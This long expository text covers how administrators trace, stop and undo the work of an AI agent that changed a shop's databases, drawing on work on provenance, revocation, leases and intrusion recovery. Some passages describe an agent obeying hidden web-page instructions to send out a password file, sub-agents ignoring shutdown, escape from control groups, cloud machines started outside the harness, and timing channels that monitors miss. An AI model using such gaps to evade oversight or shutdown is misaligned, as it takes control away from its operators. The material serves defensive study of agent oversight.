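Suppose the shop's logs contain 80 of the agent's changes, and an inspection of the databases and accounts finds 60, of which 48 are also in the logs. The logs therefore caught 48 of the 60 changes that the inspection found, or 80%. If they also caught 80% of everything else, there were 100 changes in all. The two sources together show 92, so about 8 are missing from both:

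missing ≈ (only in the inspection × only in the logs) / (in both) = (12 × 32) / 48 = 8

To test this, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while killing and restarting the programs that forward the logs. On average, 6.8% of actions were missing from every record. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults on the laptop that ran the experiment. If those count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, too uncertain to meet the study's standard of 90%.

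With two kinds of log but no inspection, the interval was right in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed entries from both. An organization that keeps its transcripts and gateway log on one server risks the same loss.

The method can also fail without any sign. It assumes that inspection is as likely to find actions missing from the logs as actions the logs recorded. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that leave nothing to inspect, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before. If the shop's sub-agent pasted an address into a website, that would leave no trace in either database, so an estimate based on them could easily miss it.

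### Provenance graphs

A list of actions doesn't show which ones led to the wrong order numbers, or what those numbers affected. The administrator needs a *provenance graph* to trace this. Its nodes are processes, files, messages and identities. An edge connects two nodes if one may have influenced the other, for example because a process read a file or started another process.

The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard vocabulary for such graphs, called W3C PROV. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains the vocabulary's three kinds of node. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is something that happens to data, and an *agent* is the person or program responsible. In the shop, the settings file is an entity that "was generated by" an activity, running the script. That activity "used" the script's text, another entity, and "was associated with" the AI agent.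 Ding and colleagues would also want a path from each outside effect to the stored permission or instruction that authorized it.

Here is a short, simplified log from the shop:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes a file of new order numbers |
| 2 | A colleague writes a price file |
| 3 | The agent starts the sync process |
| 4 | The sync process reads the number file |
| 5 | The sync process writes the orders table |
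| 6 | The sync process reads the price file |
| 7 | A mail script reads the orders table |
| 8 | The mail script sends 200 emails |

The *backward search* looks for causes. It starts from the faulty orders table and reads the log from the end. Events 8, 7 and 6 didn't change the table, so the search skips them. At time 5 the sync process wrote the table, so the search adds the process to the graph and then looks only for things that influenced it before time 5. It adds the number file at time 4 and the agent at time 3. It skips event 2 because the sync process read the price file only after writing the table. Event 1 then adds an edge from the agent to the number file, which is where the mistake was.

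The *forward search* looks for everything affected, starting from the number file and reading the log in order. It adds the sync process at time 4, the orders table at 5, the mail script at 7 and the emails at 8.

The backward search comes from BackTracker, a system for investigating break-ins that researchers at the University of Michigan built in 2003. In one test, they left a computer open to attackers and logged 155,344 objects and 1.2 million events in a day. The backward search cut the number of objects to 5,281, and filters for common sources of noise cut it to 24, few enough for someone to read. Logging slowed a very busy machine by 9% and took up 1.2 gigabytes a day.

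In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues added the forward search and extended both searches across a network by matching each message one machine sent with the same message received by another. They released a worm among four web servers while ordinary traffic continued. From an alert on one server, the system traced the worm back to the server where it had entered and then forward to the other two. Like the checkpoint, these searches work only on machines the investigator controls. *Minos* (2026) uses four cooperating language-model agents for the backward search and reports more accurate and more compact reconstructions than earlier methods on 14 attack scenarios.

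A forward search from the agent gives the administrator a list of candidates for the footprint, but the list doesn't match the footprint exactly. If a customer's new order passed through the sync process unchanged, the search will reach the order even though it would have been the same without the agent. The search will also miss things that the agent prevented. If the move kept the nightly backup from starting, the log contains no backup for the search to reach.

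### Dependency explosion

In practice, the sync process updates the orders table by sending a request to the database server, a single program that runs for months and reads and writes data for everyone in the shop. The operating system can detect that this program read something and later wrote something, but not which read the write depended on.

The cautious assumption, which Ma, Zhai and colleagues stated in a 2017 talk, is that each write depends on every earlier read by the same process. Suppose the server alternates between 100 reads and 100 writes. The first write may depend on one read, the second on two, and the last on all 100, which makes

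1 + 2 + … + 100 = (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050

possible dependencies. If each write really depended only on the read just before it, 100 of these are true and 98% are false. With 1,000 reads and 1,000 writes there are 500,500. This is called *dependency explosion*, and because of it a forward search from one early read would mark everything the server wrote afterwards as affected.

Several methods reduce the number of recorded dependencies, but each has a drawback. One method is to split the process into units of work. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) did this for programs that handle one event after another, and reported much better accuracy with low overhead. If each unit in the example contains one read and one write, the 5,050 dependencies fall to 100. But a program may keep data from one unit in memory and use it in a later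 one, and the record will miss that dependency unless the method tracks it separately.

Another method accurately tracks each piece of data inside the program, but it makes programs run 2 to 10 times slower or worse, according to the survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020). *HADES* (2024) groups activity by login session. This also reduces false links between machines, but it would not separate two agents that share a login.

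The easiest method is to filter out files that nearly every program uses. For example, the login program reads and writes a shared file of current users, so each new login appears to depend on all earlier ones. King and colleagues warn that any such filter may hide an important step.

An agent's context, the text that the model receives before each reply, raises the same difficulty. It usually contains the results of earlier tool calls, any of which may have influenced the next call. After 100 results and 100 calls, there are again 5,050 possible links. Splitting the run into units doesn't help much, because the context is meant to carry information from one step to the next.

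*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, favors a graph of typed events, such as memory reads and tool results, over a flat chronological transcript. Such a graph requires a rule for which events to connect. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) connects events only where there is a definite match. For instance, it links a tool's result to a later call if the call used an identifier from the result, such as a transaction number. It would link the creation of the shop's service account to a later call that named the account. But if the agent had decided to renumber the orders after reading a customer's complaint about long numbers, no identifier would link the complaint to the renumbering.

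*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another system for running agents, is just as cautious. Its graph contains only links that the software recorded explicitly and flags required evidence that is missing. It is not meant to show what influenced the model. The paper contrasts this with AttriGuard, a method that reruns the agent under altered conditions to see whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted material. A rerun comes closer to the comparison that defines a footprint, but a language model's output can vary from run to run, so one changed call would be weak evidence.

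### Systems that trace agents

Since 2025, several research groups have built provenance tools specifically for AI agents. Two of the three tools in the table use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

| System | Tested by | What it records | Evidence of coverage | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight* | Messages to and from the model; processes, files and connections | Three case studies, with no coverage rate | 0.4% to 4.9% on three coding tasks |
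| Agent-Warden | Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden* | Processes, and the reading, writing and renaming of ordinary files | The expected chain in all 120 runs of one scripted scenario | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| PROV-AGENT | Souza and colleagues | Tool runs, prompts, replies and data, where developers have added capture code | Example queries on one manufacturing workflow | Not measured |

AgentSight is designed to connect a model's output with what the computer did. It reads the model's messages at the point where the program encrypts or decrypts them. It then links a reply to a system event if the event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants, if it followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if the same file name, address or command appears in both. In one case study, a web page contained hidden instructions to send a password file to an outside server, and the agent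 followed them. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and condensed 521 events to 37.

A monitor records only the events that its developers chose to watch. Cui and colleagues' own kernel monitor misses changes that a program makes to files through memory, as well as reads and writes made through a newer Linux interface. Zheng and colleagues argue that monitoring in the kernel leaves no system action unobserved, but they did not measure this, and these gaps are reasons to doubt it.

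AgentSight's time window also suits commands that run immediately. If the shop's agent had scheduled the copying for midnight, the server's scheduler would have started the job hours later, and the job would not have been a descendant of the agent's process. Only matching text could link the job to the agent.

Agent-Warden handles this case better because any file a marked process writes also gets the mark, as does any process that later reads the file. In the test, a script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. Langfuse, a common tool for recording what happens inside an agent's own software, lost track of the activity at that point, while Agent-Warden traced it in all 120 runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to exercise Agent-Warden's rules, though, so the result doesn't show how much of a real agent's work it would catch.

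The marks have drawbacks too. They are kept in memory, so they disappear when the server restarts. They can also still cause dependency explosion. If the scheduler reads a file that the agent wrote, the scheduler becomes marked, along with every job it starts from then on, including the nightly backup.

PROV-AGENT works at a higher level, as a general model for workflows that include AI agents. Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on a workflow being developed for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent chooses the settings for each layer and each choice influences the next. An engineer can trace a bad layer back to the prompt and sensor readings behind it, and forward to the layers it affected. The live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development. The system would clearly show what tools with capture code did, but not what a script did on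 its own.

### Influence without a message

All these methods track things that pass from one place to another, such as files or network packets. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a difficulty with this, the *confinement problem* of how to stop a program that works on private data from passing the data to anyone else. The program can leak data even if its messages are blocked, because programs on the same machine share a processor, a disk and a clock. One program can keep the processor busy for a second to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0. Another can read the signal by timing its own work, while the logs would show both doing ordinary calculations.

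Cui and colleagues say Agent-Warden can't detect timing channels like this. Recording for longer wouldn't solve the problem, because almost anything two programs share can carry a signal, and treating every change in processor load as a possible message would link everything in the log to everything else.

For the shop, accidents are a more likely problem than secret signals. If the sync process fills the disk, a colleague's price update may fail. That failure is part of the agent's footprint, but a graph of reads and writes would have no edge between the two programs because no file or message passed between them.

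The usual reply is that such channels can be slowed, even if nobody can close them all. At one bit per second, a program would need about two and a half years to leak a 10-megabyte customer database. But it could leak a 128-bit key in about two minutes, so a limit that protects the database may not protect the key.

The other remedy is to share less. If the shop gives the agent its own server, the agent can no longer fill a colleague's disk, and nobody else's program can time the agent's use of the processor. The two databases and the mail service have to stay shared, because the agent's job is to change them.

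## Finding and stopping what keeps running

The administrator can't usefully restore the order records while anything is still changing them. The administrator first has to stop the sync process, the sub-agent, any copying job scheduled for midnight, and anyone who has the API key.

### Processes that outlive their parents

Every process on a Linux server has a parent, normally the process that started it, so the processes form a tree. In the shop, the harness started a shell (a program that runs typed commands), the shell started the agent's script, and the script started the sync process, number 4812:

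harness → shell → script → sync process (4812)

The script finished a second later, but a process doesn't stop just because its parent has. It becomes an orphan and gets a new parent. According to the Linux manual pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, this is normally "init", the first process on the system, unless a closer ancestor has registered to adopt orphans. An administrator who follows the process tree down from the harness won't find process 4812, because it is now directly under init, among the server's ordinary background programs. A log of operating-system events would still show what started it, if someone had turned the log on beforehand.

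Users of coding agents regularly run into this. In May 2026 a user of the code editor Cursor reported on its forum, in *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, that four test runs started by the agent had each kept a processor core busy for 19 to 25 hours or more, although the user had closed Cursor. A reply called this a known bug, in which the wrapper that confines the agent's commands can hang, the agent tries again, and nothing cleans up the earlier attempt. The suggested remedy was to end every process whose command contained "bun test", which would also end any such test the user had started by hand. On the same forum, Aniket_B, in *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*, counted the helper programs that connect Cursor to outside tools. Seven were always in use, but the number left running as orphans rose to 7 after one restart and 42 after five.

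Some processes are meant to outlive their window. Sessions in Claude Code's *agent view*, for example, keep running after the user closes it, so that people can leave long tasks unattended. The administrator therefore can't tell from a missing parent process whether anybody still wants the orphan. Giving the agent its own user account on the server makes its processes easier to find, because an orphan normally keeps the account it started under. If the agent shares an account with a colleague, a list of that account's processes will include the colleague's programs too.

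Like Claude Code's stop tool, agent frameworks can report success too early. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents, and in every one, some tool could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

### Ending a whole set at once

A cleanup program that lists a group of related processes and then ends them one at a time can miss processes that start after it makes the list. Suppose it lists processes A, B and C, and ends A and B. Before it gets to C, C starts D. The program then ends C and reports success, but D is still running because it was not on the list.

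Linux has a feature called control groups that avoids this. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process joins the group of the process that started it. A process stays in its group even after its parent exits. If the harness had put the agent's shell in its own group, process 4812 would still be in that group.

The administrator controls the group through small files. Writing to one freezes every process in the group and in any groups inside it, so the administrator can examine them before killing them and losing what they hold in memory. Writing to another kills them all, and the kernel ensures that this includes any process starting at that moment. A third file contains "populated 1" while any process in the group is alive and "populated 0" when none is, so a cleanup program can wait for the change to 0 before it starts. This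 file is enough to tell whether any process in one group on one machine is still running.

The group has to exist before the agent starts anything, since moving a process into a group doesn't move the children it already has. The program that stops the agent also has to stop every process in the group. systemd, which manages background services on most Linux servers, can be set to end only a service's main process. The Linux manual page *systemd.kill(5)* advises against this setting because the other processes keep running while systemd counts the service as stopped.

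A container goes further by giving its programs their own set of process numbers, starting from 1. Process 1 becomes the parent of any orphaned process in the container. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the container and prevents new ones from starting. According to the Linux manual pages, a process can move into a container nested inside its own but can't move out into the enclosing one.

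An agent with full administrator rights can get around control groups by moving a process into a different one. Heo explains that an ordinary Linux user can't do this, because moving a process out of its part of the tree requires write access to a group higher up. The shop's agent should therefore run as an ordinary user, without access to an administrator's password.

A killed process also can't finish what it was doing. If process 4812 is killed in the middle of a batch, the new database may contain only part of the batch.

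### Work that other programs will start

A control group contains the processes that descend from the agent's own processes on one machine. But an agent can also give work to a program that was already running. The copying scheduled for midnight, for example, would run in the scheduler's group, so killing the agent's group at noon would not stop it.

| What the agent may have left | What will start or continue it | Where to look | How to stop it |
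|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | The server's scheduler | The scheduler's list for every account | Delete the entry and end any run in progress |
| Rule inside the database that runs when an order changes | The database server | The database's list of such rules | Switch the rule off |
| Message waiting in a queue | Whichever program reads the queue next | The queue, including messages waiting for another try | Pause the readers, then remove the message |
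| Request that another company call the shop's server after some event | That company | The settings of the shop's account there | Delete the request and refuse the calls |
| Rented cloud machine | The cloud company | The company's list of machines, in every region | Check what the machine has started, then shut it down |
| Sub-agent at another company | That company's harness | The company's records | Ask the company to stop it |

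*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines a *carrier* as anything that can keep or use an agent's authority after the agent has gone. In its main example, a service confirms that it has cancelled a task, the owner revokes the token that started the task, and the local process exits. The task appears to have stopped, but a queue has already accepted a message from it, and a program elsewhere can still read that message and complete a reservation that the agent made.

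Each row of the table needs its own search, and the administrator can only search services that somebody knows the agent used. A cloud machine in an account the agent opened for itself won't appear on any list the shop has.

### Knowing when every sub-agent has finished

Sub-agents may run on several machines, so no single control group contains them all. Asking each one whether it is busy can miss one that is still working. Suppose sub-agent D reports that it is idle, then receives a message from sub-agent A that gives it more work. A has nothing left to do, so it reports that it is idle too. Both reports were true when made, but D is now working.

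The computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution in 1980. Every participant counts the instructions it has sent for which it has not yet received an acknowledgement. Three rules govern the acknowledgements:

1. A participant that receives its first instruction remembers who sent it and holds back the acknowledgement.
2. If it receives another instruction while it is still involved, it acknowledges that one at once.
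3. When it has no work left and its count is zero, it acknowledges the first instruction and drops out.

The parent that started everything has no parent of its own to report to. When it has no work left and its count is zero, all the others have finished too.

Suppose the shop's agent, P, has three sub-agents, A, B and C, each checking a third of the customer addresses. A recruits another sub-agent, D, to check foreign addresses, and B later sends D some too. The columns on the right show each agent's count after each step, with a dash if the agent isn't involved.

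| Step | Event | P | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P instructs A, B and C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | A instructs D | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B instructs D, which acknowledges at once | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | C finishes and acknowledges to P | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 5 | B finishes and acknowledges to P | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 6 | A runs out of work but waits for D | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
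| 7 | D finishes both jobs and acknowledges to A | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 8 | A acknowledges to P | 0 | – | – | – | – |

At step 5, B drops out while D is still working through B's addresses. This is safe because D hasn't acknowledged A's instruction, so A can't acknowledge P's. A chain of held-back acknowledgements connects every agent still involved to P. An instruction still in transit also counts, because the sender adds it to its count when sending it. P's count therefore can't reach zero while any agent is working.

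The method assumes that acknowledgements arrive. If D crashes, A waits forever for D's acknowledgement, and P never announces the end. For a cleanup, this is better than announcing the end too early, because somebody will eventually investigate the delay.

A more serious problem arises if agents recruit each other in a way the protocol doesn't record. Suppose D can't read some of the addresses and writes "please check these" in a spreadsheet that several of the shop's agents share. Another agent, E, sees the note and starts checking. D never sent E an instruction, so D's count stays at 0. D acknowledges to A, A acknowledges to P, and P reports that everything has finished. Every agent has followed all three rules, but E is still working. E could even leave a note in the same spreadsheet that sets A to work again after P's announcement.

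In ordinary distributed software, programmers decide which messages start work, so they can count all of them. But a language model may treat almost any text as a request, including a customer's email or a comment in code. The shop could have its harness count every read of the shared spreadsheet as a message from whoever wrote the text. This is the same complete mediation that a complete log requires, and it also works only within the shop's own systems.

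The administrator would get only a partial answer, even from a correct announcement. Zhu and Wang point out that a scheduled job or a working credential can still cause an effect when every process is idle. A process can also be legitimately busy with work from someone else.

### Passing the shutdown on

Dijkstra and Scholten's method detects that work has ended but doesn't end it. To shut everything down, P has to tell A, B and C to stop, and A has to tell D. AI safety researchers have asked what would make an agent do this reliably. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, is about designing agents that let people correct them or switch them off. One of its requirements is that the shutdown behavior extend to any new agents or subsystems the agent creates.

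An ordinary goal gives an agent no reason to meet this requirement. If the agent earns a point for each address checked, a sub-agent that ignores the stop button will earn it more points than one that obeys. An agent could evade an impact penalty in a similar way, by building a sub-agent. Soares and colleagues analyzed several utility functions (formal descriptions of an agent's goals) in simple settings, and none met all the requirements they had set.

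The shop's harness can keep its own list of the sub-agents it starts, pass on the stop signal, and kill their processes if they don't respond, without the parent agent's cooperation. But an agent with a key to a cloud account can rent a machine and start a sub-agent there without the harness, so whether shutdown reaches every sub-agent depends heavily on which credentials the agent has.

### Who issued what

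Credentials can produce other credentials, so the administrator needs a graph of who or what issued each one. In the shop, it might look like this:

```
administrator's login
└── service account
    ├── API key (used by the sync process)
    └── agent's token
        └── sub-agent's token
            └── booking token (issued by a courier company)
```

In a *cascading revocation*, cancelling one entry also cancels everything below it. If the administrator revokes the agent's token, the sub-agent's token and the booking token should stop working too. The administrator should revoke the agent's token before the sub-agent's, because otherwise the agent can issue the sub-agent another. The administrator should also delete the service account, which may otherwise stay registered.

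The cascade tends to fail where it has to cross from one organization to another. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) notes that usually only the issuer of a certificate can revoke it. So the shop can cancel the sub-agent's token but has to ask the courier company to cancel the booking token. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software at each company that would receive the revocation and refuse anything presented under the cancelled credential. If the courier company isn't told of the revocation, the shop may be legally bound by a booking made afterward. At common law, someone who presented an agent as authorized can remain responsible to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard that its authority has ended.

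### Cutting off the right agents

A cascade can also cut off too much, because two agents may have authorized the same sub-agent. Suppose the shop has a second agent that handles returns. Both agents use one address checker, which in turn uses the courier company's agent:

```
owner ──> database agent ──> address checker ──> courier's agent
owner ──> returns agent  ──> address checker
```

The owner now withdraws the database agent's permission to use the address checker. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose their authority as

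T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where G is the graph of who authorized whom, e is the withdrawn link, reach means every agent to which a path leads from the owner, and the backslash means "except for". T therefore contains the agents that had a path before and have none now. The address checker still has a path through the returns agent, so T is empty and nobody should lose anything. A simple cascade would cut off everything below the withdrawn link, which would wrongly stop both the address checker and the courier's agent.

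If the shop had no returns agent, T would contain both the address checker and the courier's agent. A cascade limited to the shop's own systems would then stop the address checker but not the courier's agent.

Working out two simultaneous withdrawals separately can give the wrong result. Suppose the owner cuts both links to the address checker. Removing either link alone leaves a path, so each withdrawal gives an empty T. Software that combined these results would revoke nothing, even though removing both links leaves no path to either agent.

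Such sharing was common in the workflows that Liu and colleagues built and tested with LangGraph, a popular framework. In 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input, some agent had more than one authorizer, and in 8 the sharing crossed organizations. The exact rule preserved all 320 shared agents that a simple cascade would have cut off. But it keeps an agent connected if even one path survives, which would be wrong for an action that needs two approvals. It is also exact only for recorded links. If the shop suspects that an intruder has taken over the database agent, it would be sensible to cut off too many agents and reconnect the unaffected ones later.

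Zhu and Wang add a condition that the path rule alone doesn't cover. The address checker may keep checking addresses for returns, but only under the returns agent's permission. If it also finishes checking the addresses from the cancelled move, the withdrawn permission still has effects through a shared agent.

### Tokens, copies and signing keys

Even revoking the right credential may not take effect immediately. Many online services use OAuth, a set of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token, which often lasts an hour or less, and perhaps a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. A 2013 OAuth standard lets the program ask the issuer to invalidate either kind. If the program revokes the refresh token, the standard recommends but doesn't require that the issuer also invalidate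 the access tokens that came from it.

How soon a revoked access token stops working depends on how services check it. Some query the issuer on every request, so they can refuse the token the next time it is used. Others check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time written in the token, which is faster and works even if the issuer is offline. If the agent receives a one-hour token at 11:50 and the administrator revokes it at noon, these services will keep accepting it until 12:50. Services that store the issuer's responses for a few minutes may keep accepting the token until the stored response expires.

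Copies of a credential behave differently from tokens issued using another credential. If the sync process, the sub-agent and a stranger all have the same API key, revoking it stops all three, so the administrator doesn't need to find each copy first. But it is hard to tell from the host's log which holder did what, and any of them may already have used the key to create an account or a second key, which will survive unless the cascade reaches it. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can also give an agent access long after its user meant the access to end, so old copies are worth looking for even when nothing seems wrong.

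The most dangerous thing to leave behind is a *signing key*, the secret an issuer uses to sign tokens. Services that rely on signatures will accept any token signed with it. Someone who has copied the key can make tokens on their own computer, for any account and with any expiry date. The issuer's list won't contain these tokens, so they will still work after every token on the list is revoked. The issuer has to replace the signing key and get every service to stop trusting the old one. This also invalidates the legitimate tokens signed with the old key, so everyone has to log in again. An account that can create other accounts is a milder problem, because each new account appears in a list of users.

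It is easier to find and stop what an agent has left running when the agent has its own identity, separate from the user's. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* distinguishes the two identities along a chain of delegated actions. If the shop's agent had used the administrator's login instead of its own, its actions would appear in the host's log as the administrator's, and cancelling the login would lock the administrator out during the cleanup.

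### Refusing late requests

Revoking a token stops new requests but may not stop an operation that a service has already accepted. The service may check the token only when it queues the operation. Zhu and Wang therefore add a second check when the operation takes effect.

In their protocol, each permission has a version number. To shut an agent down, a central ledger first moves the permission from version 1 to version 2 and issues nothing more under version 1. They call this the *cut*. Every service that can carry out an effect then sets up a *fence*, which refuses any operation that depends on version 1, even one already in a queue. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence was in place, and a coordinator compares the messages that services sent each other with those that arrived, to find any still in transit.

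There are three possible outcomes. "Quiescent" means the old permission can no longer cause an effect at any registered service. "Not quiescent" means something is known to be live, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. A service that doesn't respond in time stays indeterminate, however long the administrator waits.

The tests of the protocol ran on one machine, with a real process attempting an effect it had scheduled before the shutdown. After an acknowledged cancellation alone, the effect went through in both trials. After a cut without a fence, it went through in the only trial. After a cut and a fence, the program blocked it in both trials, and also after a restart and when a process was using an out-of-date copy of the ledger. The small number of trials matters less than usual because the tests were deterministic. A bigger limitation is that the tests included no outside company's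 service, and the result depends on services offering a fence.

For the shop, the database host would have to reject the midnight job's old permission. The job would still start, but it would fail. If the mail service has no fence, the result of the whole shutdown is "indeterminate", even if everything else is fine.

### Leases

All these methods need a list, for example of processes, issued tokens or participating services. Leases need much less, because they expire unless someone renews them. Computer scientists proposed them in the 1980s to keep copies of files consistent across a network, and the principle also works for an agent's permissions.

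Suppose every lease in the shop lasts at most an hour unless renewed, and at noon the administrator stops all renewals and new leases. Every remaining lease began or was last renewed by noon, so all of them end by one o'clock. This includes leases that nobody listed, such as those held by a sub-agent that nobody knows about.

The argument holds only if the administrator has stopped every issuer. If a sub-agent can grant its own leases, it might give another agent a full hour at 12:59, and that agent might do the same at 1:58, so the chain could go on indefinitely. The usual remedy is to make each lease end no later than the one it came from, so that every lease ends by one o'clock, however long the chain is. This fails if someone steals the signing key, because they can then write any expiry date.

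Services also have to check the expiry time for each action, with clocks that roughly agree. A service whose clock is two minutes slow will accept a lease until 1:02. If it checks the lease only when it accepts a job, a job accepted at the last moment may run for some time afterwards. A safer estimate is

latest effect = time issuing stopped + longest lease + largest clock error + longest time an accepted job can wait and run

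If the clock error is two minutes and jobs finish within ten minutes of being accepted, the shop can expect activity to stop by 1:12. If the service can hold an accepted job until midnight, the shop can expect activity to stop by midnight plus the time the job takes.

The estimate covers only things that have leases, so it excludes ordinary user accounts with no expiry date and rented machines that run until someone stops paying. The shop could extend the method to these by giving the accounts an end date and having the machines shut themselves down unless the harness renews them.

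A fast program can do a lot in an hour. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated revocation in agent systems and compared time limits with limits on the number of uses. In one scenario, an agent acts 100 times per unit of time and holds a lease of 60 units, so the lease alone would allow as many as 6,000 actions after a revocation, compared with 50 for a credential limited to 50 uses. In another scenario, with a chain of three agents and a network delay, about 15 actions on average still got through when revocations were sent immediately. A limit on uses would suit the shop's emails, where 200 messages did the damage in far less than an hour, but it would suit the sync process badly, because that process makes thousands of requests even when it is working properly.

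Someone also has to decide what may renew a lease. If process 4812 can renew its own lease, the lease will never run out. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes credentials that depend on a regular signal from the parent, so sub-agents lose access within a limited time after the parent stops. But if the parent crashes, its healthy sub-agents lose access too.

Leases cause the most difficulty for long tasks. If moving the database takes ten hours, one-hour leases need 9 renewals and five-minute leases need 119. Shorter leases set an earlier deadline for the work to stop if they aren't renewed, but they also make the work depend more on the issuer. With one-hour leases renewed every half hour, the copying can survive an outage of nearly 30 minutes at the issuer, while with five-minute leases renewed halfway through, a three-minute outage can interrupt it. If the copying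 runs at a steady pace and loses its lease after nine hours, nine-tenths of the orders will be in the new database, and the administrator will have to either restart the copying or remove those orders.

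## Restoring changed systems and compensating for outside actions

Once the sync process, the sub-agent and the scheduled jobs have stopped, the administrator can start undoing what they did. The shop can write old values back into its own files and databases, but it can only ask the courier company or the mail service for a further action, such as a cancellation.

### Snapshots

A *snapshot* preserves a disk or database as it was at one moment. Taking one is usually quick because the system only keeps the old version of any data that changes later, rather than copying everything at once. Restoring the snapshot brings back those old versions.

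Restoring a snapshot removes everyone's later changes, not just the agent's, as does reinstalling a server from an image. If the shop takes a snapshot at nine and restores it at five, it loses the day's orders. The payment company still has the charges for those orders, so customers have paid for goods that the shop has no record of selling.

In *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) measured how many legitimate changes restoring a snapshot can undo. They ran a photo-album website with simulated users for about a week and staged six incidents, including break-ins and administrators' mistakes. Repairing an incident correctly took between 3 and 739 corrections. Restoring a snapshot a day later reversed between 633 and 1,877 legitimate changes, even though the test assumed a snapshot from just before the incident. After a week, the range was 2,557 to 5,338. A snapshot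 is therefore a good remedy if someone catches the mistake within minutes, or if nobody but the agent uses the machine.

### Undoing only the agent's changes

*Selective undo* is meant to remove the effects of a bad action while keeping other changes. The administrator marks the action, and software searches forward through a provenance graph to find everything that depended on it, rolls that back and replays the legitimate work. Systems differ mainly in how they treat legitimate work done after the mistake.

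Goel and colleagues' system, Taser, marks any process that read an affected file and any file that an affected process wrote. For each marked file, it restores an old version from a snapshot, then repeats the legitimate changes made before the file was affected. It leaves all other files alone. In the six incidents, Taser wrongly reversed at most 11 changes and missed at most two of the attacker's.

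These results took some tuning by hand. Every login reads the password file, so when an attacker edited that file, Taser marked every later login as affected. Goel and colleagues configured Taser to ignore the file, but it then missed the attacker's second visit under two of its three settings. The web server also caused dependency explosion. When Taser treated the server as a single process, it wrongly reversed as many as 701 changes. Tracking each connection separately reduced this to 11.

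Taser also can't redo work built on bad data. In one incident, an attacker deleted database records and legitimate users then added new ones. Taser restored the database files to their state just before the deletion. It flagged the later additions as conflicts but couldn't recover them. The shop would have the same problem with orders that arrived during the move.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes Retro, a system that handles this by rerunning later work. Retro rolls back whatever the bad action changed, removes the action from the history and reruns any later action that now has different input. It then does the same for anything those actions influenced. In a similar database incident, Retro rolled back the database and reran a user's update script, which preserved the later changes.

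Rerunning everything that read a changed file would take far too long, so Retro first checks whether the part each action used has changed. If an attacker added an account to the password file but Alice's entry is the same, Alice's login doesn't need to be rerun. In a test where an attacker had changed the administrator's password, this check cut the number of processes to repair from 430 to 1.

Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks it was tested on. Six repairs needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two required users to redo some of their work. Recording enough detail to make these repairs added 35% to the running time of a website for submitting conference papers and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Heavier workloads took 89% to 127% longer and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. A 2-terabyte disk would hold more than a year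 of the website's logs but only about two weeks of the largest logs, and Retro can't undo an action after deleting the log of it.

A second run can also turn out differently for trivial reasons. After Retro removed an attacker's account, rerunning the command that had created Alice's account would have given her a different user number, because the attacker's number was now free. Retro would then have had to rerun everything Alice had done under her old number. Kim and colleagues changed the command to try the original number first. A shop that numbers its orders in sequence would need a similar fix, because replaying a day of orders could otherwise renumber them.

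Rerunning can produce a result that nobody agreed to. Suppose the agent mistakenly cut the price of a mug from $10 to $1, and a customer then bought three. Taser would either remove the $3 order or leave it alone, depending on how cautiously it traced dependencies. Retro would restore the price and rerun the purchase, which would now come to $30. Because the new reply to the customer would differ from the one already sent, Retro would stop and prompt the administrator for a decision. A person would have to decide whether the shop should honor the lower price, since no log can determine that.

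Later systems apply selective undo to websites. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues) describes Warp, which rolls back only parts of a database and replays the legitimate actions that followed. An administrator can also apply a security fix retroactively, and Warp then repairs the damage without anyone having to find the attack. The shop's equivalent would be to correct the renumbering script and rerun the move as if the script had always been right.

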